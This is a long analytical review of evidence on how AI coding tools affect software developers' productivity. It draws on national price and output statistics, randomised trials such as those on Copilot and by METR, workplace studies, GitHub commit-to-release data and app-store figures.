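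In official American statistics, software prices have almost stopped falling. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Price Index for Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products*, the price of prepackaged software, which companies sell in standard form, fell by about 11% a year between 1985 and 1993, and by an average of 4% a year from then until 2017. Between 2022 and 2024, as AI coding tools spread, it rose by 2.3%. The price of custom software, which one firm writes for another, fell by only 0.6% over the same two years.

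AI may not yet have made software cheaper for buyers, but the price index may also be missing improvements in quality. When a publisher releases a much better version of a program, the Bureau of Labor Statistics asks how much the new features cost to develop and uses the answer to adjust the price for quality. If AI halves the cost of developing a feature, the adjustment also halves, even though the feature is just as useful. Measured productivity growth is then too low, and the error grows as AI tools improve.

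Other estimates show software prices falling much faster. Fleming calculated that the price of software used by businesses fell by 6.4% a year in 2015–21, while the official index fell by 2.0%. The 4.4-point gap is twice the acceleration in Bessen's series. Fleming had to assume that in-house programmers became more productive at the same rate as those at software companies, which nobody has measured directly. *Seasonality and Prepackaged Software Price Indexes* used sales records from shop scanners and found that the price of prepackaged software of constant quality fell by 16.8% a year in 1997–2003. For software in general, Fleming cites an estimated fall of 5.5% a year in 1994–2004.

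An error that is the same every year lowers both of Bessen's growth rates equally, so it cannot explain why the second is higher. It does matter for Brooks's test, but adding Fleming's full 4.4 points to the recent 6.0% would still give only about 10% a year, far below 26%. This probably overcorrects, since Bessen cites Fleming's price declines as comparable to his own.

Software that a business writes for its own use, called "own-account" software, is harder still to measure because nobody sells it. Maharaj, Forshay and Janocha Redmond (2026), in *AI and the rise of software investment*, treat it as one of three kinds of software investment, alongside prepackaged and custom. The Bureau of Economic Analysis values it by what it costs to make. According to Fleming, the bureau roughly doubles programmers' wages to cover other expenses, then halves the total because it assumes they spend half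 their time on new or improved software. A programmer on $150,000 a year therefore counts as producing about $150,000 of software, however much they write.

To turn this cost into a quantity, the bureau assumes that programmers become more productive at a fixed average rate. Measured output would therefore hardly change if AI suddenly doubled what in-house teams could write, and it would fall if a bank used AI to write the same programs with half the staff. The error could be large, because software companies employ fewer than half of American developers. The three industries that Fleming studied had about 814,000 developers, programmers and testers in 2020.

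Free software barely counts in measured output. An employee who spends the year improving an open-source program is counted as a developer but adds nothing to sales, so measured productivity is too low. But other companies can build on the program and sell more with the same staff, so part of its value appears in their figures.

Some errors make AI's effect on coding look too large. AI products are software, as Maharaj and colleagues point out, so a chatbot subscription can raise software sales without any developer working faster. Output per developer also rises when a company sells the same program to more customers. Brooks observed that *n* copies of a program multiply its developers' productivity by *n*, and he thought the growth of the mass market was the most important long-run trend in software. Worldwide sales of subscription software, usually standard programs that many customers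 share, grew by almost 19% a year in 2016–22, which may explain part of the fast growth before AI.

Output per developer also differs from TFP, because developers now use more purchased services and equipment, including rented computers and AI models. Fleming put TFP growth in business software departments at only 0.6% a year in 2007–21, although he assumed that their output per developer grew by about 3% a year. Using 6.0% as the TFP growth of the software industry would probably overstate the industry's contribution to the economy.

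### Cheaper software and more developers

Employment has so far risen along with productivity because demand for software is elastic, as demand for cloth and steel was in those industries' early decades. Software output has grown 1.5 to 2.5 times as fast as output per developer, depending on which of Bessen's two rates is used. That ratio is a crude estimate of the price elasticity of demand, and probably too high, because smartphones, the internet and a growing economy would have raised demand for software even at constant prices.

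If AI made developers 50% more productive and competition passed the whole saving on to buyers, software would cost a third less. With a demand elasticity of 1.5, buyers would want 84% more software and the industry would need 22% more developers. With an elasticity of 0.5, buyers would want only 22% more software and the industry would need 18% fewer developers. Bessen sees no reason why a 50% gain should destroy jobs when a 150% gain since 2003 did not. His argument is strongest if the gain comes slowly. A 50% gain would take seven years at 6% a year. If it came in one or two years, buyers would have much less time to find uses for the extra software.

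Other employment figures are broadly consistent with his. Lemire (2026), in *The data does not show mass unemployment*, found that software developers made up a larger share of the American population in 2025 than in 2021, and that their average salary had risen slightly. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, use the profession as evidence against the idea that AI causes mass layoffs once it becomes capable enough.

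Young developers have done much worse. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) used payroll records to study occupations where AI can do much of the work, including software development. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in these occupations fell by 16% relative to occupations less exposed to AI, after allowing for changes that affected whole firms, while employment of experienced workers held steady. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reported in October that American software job listings had risen by 15% while employment among young developers had fallen by 20%. Senior roles accounted for 71% of the increase in listings between May 2025 and May 2026, according to Indeed Hiring Lab, the job site's research group. This shift towards experienced developers can raise output per developer even if nobody works faster.

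Bessen names two things that could end the growth in jobs. First, customers might have all the software they want, as buyers of cloth eventually did. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, reports more new apps but no increase in total use, which is an early hint of this. Second, AI might produce software without any human labour, so demand could keep growing without creating jobs for developers. Bessen thinks that for the near future people will still have to design new products and check that the software meets the design.

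## Trials of AI coding tools with individual developers

Trials can show how much of an increase in developers' output was caused by AI, while national statistics can show only the increase. In a trial, the experimenter decides at random who may use an AI tool, or on which tasks, so a large difference between the groups probably comes from the tool. Results for coding tools have varied widely. In one trial, AI cut the time for a task by more than half, and in another it made tasks take almost a fifth longer.

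### Early trials of GitHub Copilot

Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, describe what they believe was the first trial of an AI coding tool with professional developers. In May and June 2022 they hired 95 freelancers to write a simple HTTP server, a program that answers requests for web pages. They gave 45 of them GitHub Copilot, which suggests lines of code and whole functions as the developer types. The other 50 could use anything except Copilot, including web searches. Developers finished when their program passed twelve automatic tests, and faster developers earned more. In each group 35 people finished, taking an average of 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 minutes without it.

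That is a 55.8% saving in time, which people often quote as "55% faster", but this understates the gain. Developers who need 44.2% of the time can do about 2.26 times as much in an hour, a gain of 126%. The estimate is rough, however. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from a 21% saving to an 89% saving. An HTTP server is also a standard exercise that probably appeared many times in the training data for Copilot's model. Three of the paper's four authors worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft.

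Kevin Zheyuan Cui and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the freelancer study, tested Copilot on developers' ordinary work. They combined three field experiments covering 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a Fortune 100 company. They measured output by counting pull requests, the sets of code changes that a developer submits for colleagues to review and add to the program. Developers with Copilot produced 26% more pull requests. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) reports that junior developers got most of the gain.

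A 55.8% saving in time is equivalent to a 126% rise in output, so the gain in output fell by about four-fifths, from 126% to 26%. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of this research, describes the 26% as roughly half the earlier figure, which compares a rise in output with a saving in time. Much of the drop may come from work that Copilot doesn't speed up. If Copilot cut the time for some tasks by 55.8% and didn't affect meetings, planning and other work, those tasks would have to fill about 37% of developers' time to produce a 26% gain overall.

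Other early results varied just as widely. Programmers at the bank ANZ gained 42% on set tasks, according to *Dear Diary* (2024), itself a workplace trial. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, list *Dear Diary* and an earlier paper by Cui's team among the field experiments that found no significant change in merged pull requests (those that reviewers accept).

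### METR's trial of early 2025

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, wanted to study real work without relying on the amount of code or the number of pull requests. Developers can raise these numbers by writing longer code or splitting a job into more pull requests, and AI may encourage both.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards. Each developer listed real tasks that needed doing, such as bug fixes, divided them into pieces of no more than two hours, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For nearly all of the tasks, a simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer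 could use AI. The developers had defined the tasks before the flip, so AI could not change what counted as a task.

When the coin flip allowed AI, the developers could use any tool, or none if they thought it would not help. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour and collected screen recordings. The developers reported their working time, including time spent on changes that reviewers asked for.

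The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the AI-allowed tasks were somewhat harder, judging by the developers' forecasts, and the 19% figure adjusts for this. Output per hour was therefore about 16% lower when AI was allowed.

The same trial would have appeared to show a productivity gain if METR had measured output in lines of code. With AI, developers wrote 47% more lines for each hour a task was expected to take. They also took 19% longer, so they wrote roughly 24% more lines per hour worked but finished 16% fewer tasks per hour.

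The recordings show developers spending less time writing code and looking things up, and more time prompting the AI, waiting for it and reviewing its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. Developers were too optimistic about AI, they already knew the code very well, and the projects were large and complex. The AI was also unreliable and lacked the unwritten knowledge that long-time contributors had. With 16 people, the trial was too small to measure these factors separately. Several would matter less in a small new project or in unfamiliar code, where Becker and colleagues thought AI might well save a lot of time.

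Some critics blamed the slowdown on inexperience with the tools. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?* points out that the only participant who had used Cursor for more than 50 hours was 38% faster with AI. The programmer Simon Willison thought the trial mainly showed how long the tools take to learn. But one developer is weak evidence, and those who had used Cursor before the trial slowed down about as much as the rest. METR also saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use, though the trial could hardly have detected a benefit that comes only after that.

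### Felt speed and measured speed

Before they started, the developers in METR's trial expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterward they believed it had cut it by 20%, an estimate that was off by about 40 percentage points. Outside experts, who knew the details of the trial, were further off. On average, the 34 economists forecast a saving of 39% and the 54 machine-learning researchers forecast 38%.

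The developers could generally tell which tasks would take longer, but they misjudged how AI would affect the time needed. Their forecasts correlated about equally well with actual times for tasks with AI (0.64) and without it (0.59). Nate Rush, who co-wrote the study, told IBM's *Does AI really make coding faster?* that the study does not fully explain why they misjudged AI's effect.

People sometimes underestimate AI's help as well as overestimate it. The freelancers in the 2022 Copilot trial guessed that it made them 35% more productive, well below the measured gain. Researchers therefore can't correct survey estimates by subtracting a standard amount.

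Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers were only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. Some of that difference is real, because AI can save a lot of time on work that adds little value. For example, a researcher might use AI to build in an hour an interactive dashboard that would once have taken a week, but that was never important enough to spend a week on.

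Even the lower figures may be too high. About 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did were probably keener on AI than most. METR examined seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public results of the work for two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group.

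### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025. Ten developers from the first trial and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks from 143 projects. Becker, Rush and colleagues published the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* in February 2026 and called them unreliable.

The returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out zero effect. METR writes the first figure as "a speedup of -18%", and secondary accounts disagree about whether that means faster or slower. The figure is a change in time, so the minus sign means faster.

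The trial had trouble because many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI. Some declined to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks that they did not want to do by hand. One said they avoided submitting tasks that could take two hours with AI but would take 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks for which the coin flip had ruled out AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier. Time had become harder to record because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running.

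Most of these problems leave the tasks and people that AI helps most out of the data, so METR thinks the true time saving was probably larger, though nobody knows by how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis, found a saving of 6% across the whole sample and 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour. The highest estimate for any one developer was 25%. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that they resembled those with the largest gains, which raised the overall saving to about 20%. This assumption was deliberately generous, but it is still based on gains seen in the trial, so it cannot account for a 20-hour job that takes two hours with AI if developers kept all such jobs out.

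### Coding agents at work

Because trials have become harder to run, the best evidence on coding agents comes from companies that adopted them. According to LeadDev, Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago used data on tens of thousands of developers to study the introduction of Cursor's agent. Organisations merged 39% more pull requests after they got the agent. Code that developers later had to undo or fix did not become more common, which suggests that the increase did not come simply from merging worse code.

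Sarkar also found that more experienced developers asked the agent for plans more often and accepted its code more readily. Plushcap's summary of the study gives a 6% higher acceptance rate for each standard deviation of experience. With Copilot, the junior developers had gained most. Experience may help more with instructing an agent and judging its work than with accepting suggested lines, but a higher acceptance rate does not necessarily mean a larger gain in productivity.

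Murphy-Hill and two colleagues, all Microsoft employees, studied a newer generation of agents at the company. Engineers there began widely using Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, which developers instruct from the command line, in January 2026. The researchers used the output of engineers who never adopted either tool to predict what adopters would have done without them. Over the next four months, adopters merged 24% more pull requests than predicted, with an interval from 14.5% to 33.7%.

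The engineers chose whether to use the agents, so adopters may have differed from the rest in ways that affected the results. Reassuringly, the same method showed almost no effect (−1.1%) when it was run with a false rollout date of October 2025. Compared with their own weeks without an agent, engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used one on three days, and 50% more in weeks when they used one on five or more. This comparison is less convincing, because engineers may use an agent most in weeks when they have a lot of simple code to write.

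The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a difference small enough to be due to chance, so it had not clearly faded by April. In an earlier study of Cursor in open-source projects, a burst of extra code disappeared by the third month. Microsoft's engineers had already had access to Copilot's older features for several years, so the 24% gain is in addition to any gain from those features.

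Nobody appears to have published a randomised trial that compares developers using late-2026 models with developers using no AI. The closest is a pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), in which every participant had AI. METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active work to speed up a program that trains AI models. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

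METR also studied a whole company in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), using interviews, staff surveys and internal data. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate also describes how fast models improve, which may differ greatly from how much each developer produces.

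### From one gain to an annual rate

Each of these results is for one tool, used by particular people on particular tasks at one date, so calculating an annual rate requires at least two comparable trials. If developers produce 20% more with AI than without it in one trial, and 50% more in a repeat two years later, their output with AI has grown from 1.2 to 1.5 times their output without it. That is an increase of 25% in two years, or about 12% a year.

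The randomised trials so far do not form such a series, as their results show when converted to output.

| | Developers | Work | Result with AI | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, 2022 | 95 freelancers | one set task | 55.8% less time | +126% |
| Copilot, field experiments | 4,867 at three companies | their usual work | 26% more pull requests | +26% |
| METR, early 2025 | 16 open-source experts | tasks they chose | 19% more time | −16% |
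| METR, late 2025 | 10 of the same experts | tasks they chose | 18% less time | +22% |
| METR, late 2025 | 47 new recruits | tasks they chose | 4% less time | +4% |

AI models improved enormously between 2022 and 2025. The third row shows a much worse result than the first because METR gave the models much harder work and compared them with people who knew that work extremely well.

METR's two trials are the most comparable, because ten developers took part in both. The change from 19% more time with AI to 18% less means that output per hour with AI rose by about 45%, relative to output without it. The trials were roughly six months apart, so the annual rate would be about 110%. But both estimates are imprecise, and treating them as independent gives a range of about 5% to 100% for the six months, or about 10% to 300% a year. That range includes Moore's Law and the 26% a year needed for a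 tenfold gain in a decade, as well as rates far above and below both. The range doesn't account for the lower pay or the missing tasks. Part of the rise may also have been a one-time gain from switching to better agents.

Combining the two large studies of pull requests gives a slower rate. If Copilot raised output by 26% and command-line agents later added 24%, the total gain is 56% (1.26 × 1.24 = 1.56). That is about 12% a year from June 2022, when Copilot became generally available, to April 2026, when the Microsoft data end. This estimate is rough because the studies cover different groups of developers, the second was not randomised, and the calculation leaves out any gains from tools that came between the two. The pace could be quite different once most developers use agents.

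In METR's survey, the same people answered the same question about different years. The median respondent thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and expected it to be 2.5 times as valuable in March 2027. These answers imply that the multiple grew 54% in the first year and would grow 25% in the second. But they are memories and forecasts from people whose impressions may be badly wrong. In Bessen's national series, output per developer rose by only 19% between 2022 and 2025, including whatever growth would have happened without AI.

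Repeating one trial every year with the same tasks would solve part of the problem, but those tasks would soon become a poor sample of what developers do. As AI makes some jobs quicker, people take on more of them, including jobs they would once have skipped. Published tasks can also end up in the training data of later models. METR notes that the group without AI costs more to run each year, because the tasks that interest researchers take longer and longer to do by hand.

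METR's November pilot suggests a cheaper way to build a series of productivity estimates over time. Researchers could compare each new model with the previous one and multiply the results, as statisticians link price indexes when products change. No one would have to work without AI, and the tasks could change gradually. The comparisons would still need to cover ordinary software work, since a model that is 1.8 times as fast as its predecessor at speeding up one program may offer a much smaller gain on typical tasks. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* compares three generations of tools on GitHub by the same measures, though without random assignment.

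## From code written to software shipped

A developer who writes code faster does not necessarily finish more software. Someone still has to review the code, combine it with other people's work and decide when a new version is ready for users. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, the economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang estimate how much of the gain from AI remains after each of these steps. Their data cover more than 100,000 users of GitHub, the website where most developers store and share code.

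The study compares three generations of tools. For autocomplete, it covers people who subscribed to GitHub Copilot in the second half of 2022, when it only suggested code. Interactive agents, such as Claude Code, write and edit code across many files while the developer supervises. Autonomous agents, such as OpenAI's Codex, take on a whole task, work alone and submit a pull request. The data on both kinds of agent cover people who started using them in 2025 and run until March 2026.

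### Six stages of production

| Stage | What the study counts for each developer each week |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | Lines added plus lines deleted |
| Files | Different files changed |
| Commits | Saved sets of related changes, each with a short description |
| Pull requests | Sets of changes submitted for review |
| Projects | Different repositories (a program's code and its history) that the developer commits to |
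| Releases | The developer's recent projects that published a new version that week |

A release on GitHub is a numbered version of a program, usually published with a list of changes. To count a developer's releases in a given week, the economists took every project the developer had worked on over the past twelve weeks and counted those that published a release that week. A release therefore counts even if a colleague published it, and five releases of one project in the same week count as one.

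### Matching each adopter with an earlier developer

The economists could not assign the tools at random, so they matched each adopter with a similar developer from one year earlier. Each match had submitted a pull request on the same date in the earlier year (or in the same week, for some tools) and had never visibly adopted any of the tools. Among developers who met these conditions, the economists chose the one whose number of commits over the previous eleven weeks was closest to the adopter's.

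They then measured each person's output against their own earlier average. Suppose an adopter goes from 4 commits a week to 9, a 125% rise, and the match had gone from 4 to 5 over the same months a year earlier, a 25% rise. The estimated effect of the tool is the difference, 100 percentage points.

Using the previous year avoids comparing adopters with current non-adopters, who may be using AI privately. It also means both people face the same holidays. The pull request matters because developers often adopt a new tool at the start of a busy period, which would make almost any tool look effective. For the same reason, the main estimates come from weeks 21 to 30 after adoption. New users of agents made 259% more commits in the week they started, probably because they were experimenting, but the increase later settled at 109%.

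Before adoption, adopters' output followed the same trend as their matches' output, as expected if the matching worked. The economists also ran their method on two products without AI. GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, had no clear lasting effect. People who started using Docker, which packages a program with everything it needs to run, made 23% more commits. Docker itself may have caused some of that increase, so 23% is a cautious upper limit on how much of the measured AI effect comes from busy periods alone.

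The timing of the gains also suggests that AI caused them. Among people who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks, the effect on commits rose sharply after Anthropic released a better model, Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025. Early users of autocomplete, whose model did not change during that period, showed no such rise.

Randomised trials support the paper's findings less well than it suggests. The paper describes its 36% rise in commits from autocomplete as consistent with the earlier field experiments on Copilot. But those experiments found a 26% gain in pull requests, which rose by only 11% in the GitHub study.

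### Seventeen times the code, 1.3 times the releases

| | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Files | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured | 1.3 times |

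Each generation of tools increased output more than the last, except autonomous agents, which mostly added less than interactive ones. In every generation, the gain in lines of code was many times larger than the gain in finished work. Autonomous agents increased the number of pull requests more than the number of commits, which makes sense because they create pull requests themselves.

The last column adds up the first three, so it does not describe any one group that the economists followed from 2022 to 2026. Autocomplete users and agent users were mostly different developers. The total for releases also leaves out what autonomous agents contributed, because the data do not distinguish their part of a release from the developer's.

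Some of the growth in lines of code may be padding, since agents tend to write longer code than people do. But padding cannot explain the whole pattern, because the effect of autocomplete, where developers approve each suggestion, also shrinks from 228% for lines to 10% for releases.

The estimate for releases is the least certain. It covers only developers who had a release in the eleven weeks before they adopted the tool, about 12% of the agent users in the sample. It therefore leaves out anyone whom AI enabled to release something for the first time. The results also vary by product, from a 29% increase for Claude Code to almost none for Codex.

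Docker's adopters also had 12% more releases. If busy periods account for all of that increase, and the same error affects the estimates for AI tools, the gain from interactive agents falls from 20% to about 8% and the gain from autocomplete disappears. This correction is probably too large, because Docker makes it easier to package software, which is part of releasing it. Still, the 1.3 for releases is much less certain than the 2.8 for commits.

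How the study counts releases is also a problem, because people who work on more projects have more that might have a release in a given week. Interactive agents increased the number of projects by 26% and releases by 20%, so the rise in releases could come entirely from developers spreading their work across more projects.

### Small gains for the busiest developers

The percentages in the table are averages across people, so they give the same weight to someone who makes one commit a week as to someone who makes a hundred. If the first person goes from 1 to 2 and the second from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but their combined commits rise by only 11%.

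The least active developers gained the most. With interactive agents, commits rose by 217% in the least active quarter of developers and by 62% in the most active quarter. In the top tenth, commits rose by 12% and pull requests by 9%, while releases did not change. Lines of code fell by 3% among the tenth who had written the most.

In the next tenth down, pull requests rose by 26%, close to the 24% that Murphy-Hill and colleagues found among Microsoft's engineers. Full-time professionals may therefore gain much less than the headline figures. Total output would also rise by less, since busy developers write much of the code.

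### Why unlimited code has a limited effect

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* attributes the shrinking gains to weak links, the slow steps that production cannot skip. At each stage, developers combine the output of the previous stage with human effort, such as reviewing code or deciding how the parts should fit together. The value of extra code depends on how easily it can replace that effort, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. The study's estimate is 0.25, and any value below 1 means that the scarcer input limits output.

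With two equally important inputs and an elasticity of 0.25, the formula is:

**output = (0.5·X⁻³ + 0.5·H⁻³)^(−1/3)**

Here X is the amount of code and H is human effort, and both equal 1 before AI arrives. The power of −3 comes from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1) / 0.25 = −3.

If AI doubles the code and human effort stays the same, X⁻³ falls from 1 to 0.125. The sum in brackets is then 0.5 × 0.125 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5625, and output is 0.5625^(−1/3) = 1.21, a gain of 21%. If code grows without limit, X⁻³ falls to zero and output approaches 0.5^(−1/3) = 1.26, a gain of only 26%. The first doubling provides about four-fifths of that gain. Doubling both code and human effort would double output.

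The limit depends heavily on the elasticity.

| Elasticity of substitution | Largest gain from unlimited code, with equal weights |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 26% |
| 0.5 | 100% |
| 0.75 | 700% |
| 1 or more | no limit |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the largest possible multiple is 1/(1 − *a*), where *a* is the weight on code. The same formula limits the gain in Brooks's argument about accidental and essential work.

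To estimate the elasticity, the economists used only the results for autocomplete. Autocomplete helps only with writing lines, so any gain at a later stage must have come from the first. The best fit gave the previous stage's output a weight of 0.75 and human effort 0.25. With these values, autocomplete's 228% increase in lines should raise releases by about 9.1% after the five later stages, close to the 10.2% in the data. Unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9.5%. If the model is right, autocomplete had already achieved nearly all the gain in releases that faster code-writing alone could produce.

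With interactive agents, releases rose by 20%, compared with the 9.4% the model would predict if the agents had only written lines of code. Files, commits and pull requests also rose much more than the model predicted. The economists conclude that agents help with later stages too, for instance by summarising changes for a reviewer.

They also call their model "highly stylized". It fits two parameters to five data points and assumes every stage works the same way. It holds human effort fixed at each stage, but a developer who spends less time typing can spend more time reviewing, which would allow larger gains than the formula does.

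On the computing blog Muratbuffalo, a reviewer of *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* objects that software development is not a neat production line, since a single commit can change fifty files. The reviewer replaces the economists' formula with Amdahl's Law, a computing rule for how much faster a whole job gets when only part of it speeds up. Comparing commits with releases, the reviewer finds that the part that speeds up is about 35% of the work in all three generations. Releases could then rise by only a little over 50%, however fast that part becomes.

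The reviewer finds 35% plausible because developers would typically say they spend 20% to 40% of their week writing code. The steady share is interesting, but it rests on three pairs of numbers, and the limit assumes AI never speeds up the other 65%. The two methods also give very different limits for the same data, so neither reliably forecasts how far releases can rise.

### The effects as annual rates

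The GitHub data end almost four years after Copilot's launch, so spreading each total effect over four years gives an illustrative annual rate to compare with Moore's Law.

| | Increase over four years | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times | 104% |
| Transistor density at the pace of Moore's Law | 4 times | 41% |
| Files | 3.9 times | 41% |
| Commits | 2.8 times | 29% |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times | 26% |
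| Projects | 1.5 times | 11% |
| Releases | 1.3 times | 7% |

AI coding has therefore improved anywhere from about a sixth as fast as Moore's Law to more than twice as fast, depending on the stage. Pull requests have grown 26% a year, which would produce Brooks's tenfold gain if it continued for a decade. At their current rate, releases would take about 35 years to grow tenfold.

These figures describe only developers who adopted every generation of tools. Many developers did not, so none of the figures is a growth rate for the software industry. If adopters account for 40% of all releases and publish 30% more, total releases rise by 12%, or about 3% a year over four years. Even that is probably too high, because the busiest developers gained least. The growth would continue only if better tools kept arriving.

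The 7% for releases happens to be close to Bessen's 6.0% a year for national output per developer since 2022, but Bessen's figure also covers developers who do not use AI.

Activity across GitHub has grown much faster than the study's estimates for individual adopters. GitHub's chief operating officer, Kyle Daigle, said in April that the site was receiving 275 million commits a week (quoted in Willison, 2026). At that rate, it would receive 14 billion in a year, compared with 1 billion in 2025. Over roughly the same period, use of GitHub's service for testing and building programs only about doubled, from 1 billion minutes a week to 2.1 billion. New users and agents that commit automatically may explain much of the difference. The number of commits is becoming a poor guide to how much software people produce.

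### More new apps, but little more use

App stores show what happens after a release. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* follows four of them until May 2026. It excludes large companies such as Apple and Google, whose apps often come preinstalled.

New iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 in mid-2026, although that growth began before agents arrived. New apps on Google Play fell for a long time, reaching about 42,000 a month in January 2025, and have since recovered to about 60,000. There was no acceleration on SourceForge, an older site for desktop programs.

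The economists then added up how much people used each month's new apps in the three months after release. Apple does not publish download numbers, so they counted ratings for iPhone apps. Total use stayed roughly flat for iPhone and Android apps and continued to fall for Chrome extensions. With twice as many new apps and the same total use, the average new app gets half as much use.

A larger share of new apps also have almost no users. The share of iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%, and the share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%. The economists conclude from this that the extra apps did not give people better choices either. That goes a little too far, because the number of apps with some users may have risen even though the share fell. For example, if monthly releases rose from 40,000 to 100,000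 while the share reaching ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number reaching ten ratings would rise from 8,400 to 14,000.

The flat total could mean that the extra apps are poor, or that people have no more time and attention for apps than before, and the data are consistent with both. New apps also need time to gain users, and the study has only about a year of data since agents became common.

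Later figures show the same pattern. The research firm Sensor Tower estimates that the number of new apps in Apple's store doubled to about 560,000 in the first half of 2026, while total downloads rose by 2% to 17.6 billion, according to The Star's *‘Vibecoded’ apps are flooding the App Store. Is that good for Apple?* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times. Tilley's *The Vibe Coding Effect?* gives Sensor Tower's first-quarter figure as 235,800, up 84% on a year earlier. That leaves about 324,000 new apps for the second quarter, more than twice as many as a year before, so growth was still accelerating. MacStories' *App Store Chaos* warns that Sensor Tower has no access to Apple's own data and extrapolates from the data it can collect. But Sensor Tower's numbers agree well with the economists' count of about 100,000 new apps in April.

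One of the new app makers is Marco Pérez, a software engineer in Chicago who had never built a mobile app. The Star reports that he spent seven weeks making a news reader with AI tools. It was downloaded 1,300 times and earned him about $500. His next app, which turns photos into digital postage stamps, took about a week to make, was downloaded 20,000 times and made a profit of about $3,000. AI made these apps possible, but they add very little to measured output.

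Spending in app stores has grown a little faster than downloads. *App Store-Umsätze* (Schwarzenbach, 2026) reports Sensor Tower's estimates that worldwide revenue from apps other than games rose by 14.6% in the second quarter of 2026, to $24.4 billion, while games revenue fell by 4.5%, to $19.2 billion. Total revenue therefore grew by about 5%. Generative AI apps led the growth, and people buy them for the AI itself, so we can infer little from the increase about whether cheaper coding produced software that people wanted.

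The newest figures are from Apple, whose finance chief, Kevan Parekh, said the App Store's performance in July to September 2026 was "similar to the prior year", according to Mobilegamer.biz's *Apple says mobile gaming headwinds held App Store performance flat* (2026). Parekh pointed to weakness in mobile games and to changes in Apple's business model in some countries, so this is weak evidence about AI, but it suggests that a record number of new apps has not yet brought a surge in business.

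### Quality, private software and automated review

A count of releases gives the same weight to a small bug fix and a complete redesign. If AI lets developers put more features into each version, the value of what they ship may have risen by much more than 30%. The study also misses improvements to the many websites and online services that change continuously without publishing numbered releases on GitHub.

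Quality could equally have fallen. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) describes earlier research that linked coding agents to more complex code, which is harder to maintain. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) cites a 2025 study by DORA, a research programme at Google, in which organisations that used more AI delivered software faster but less reliably. That study compared organisations, so it does not prove that AI made the software less reliable. If it did, some of today's extra releases will create more work for developers later.

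The largest gap in the evidence is software that companies write for their own use. The GitHub study covers only public projects, and in November 2025 only 24% of the people using GitHub's own autonomous agent used it in any public project. A bank that builds a tool for its own staff already has users for it, so the crowded app stores are a poor guide to the tool's value. Companies may also review code more strictly than hobbyists do, which would tighten the bottleneck before release.

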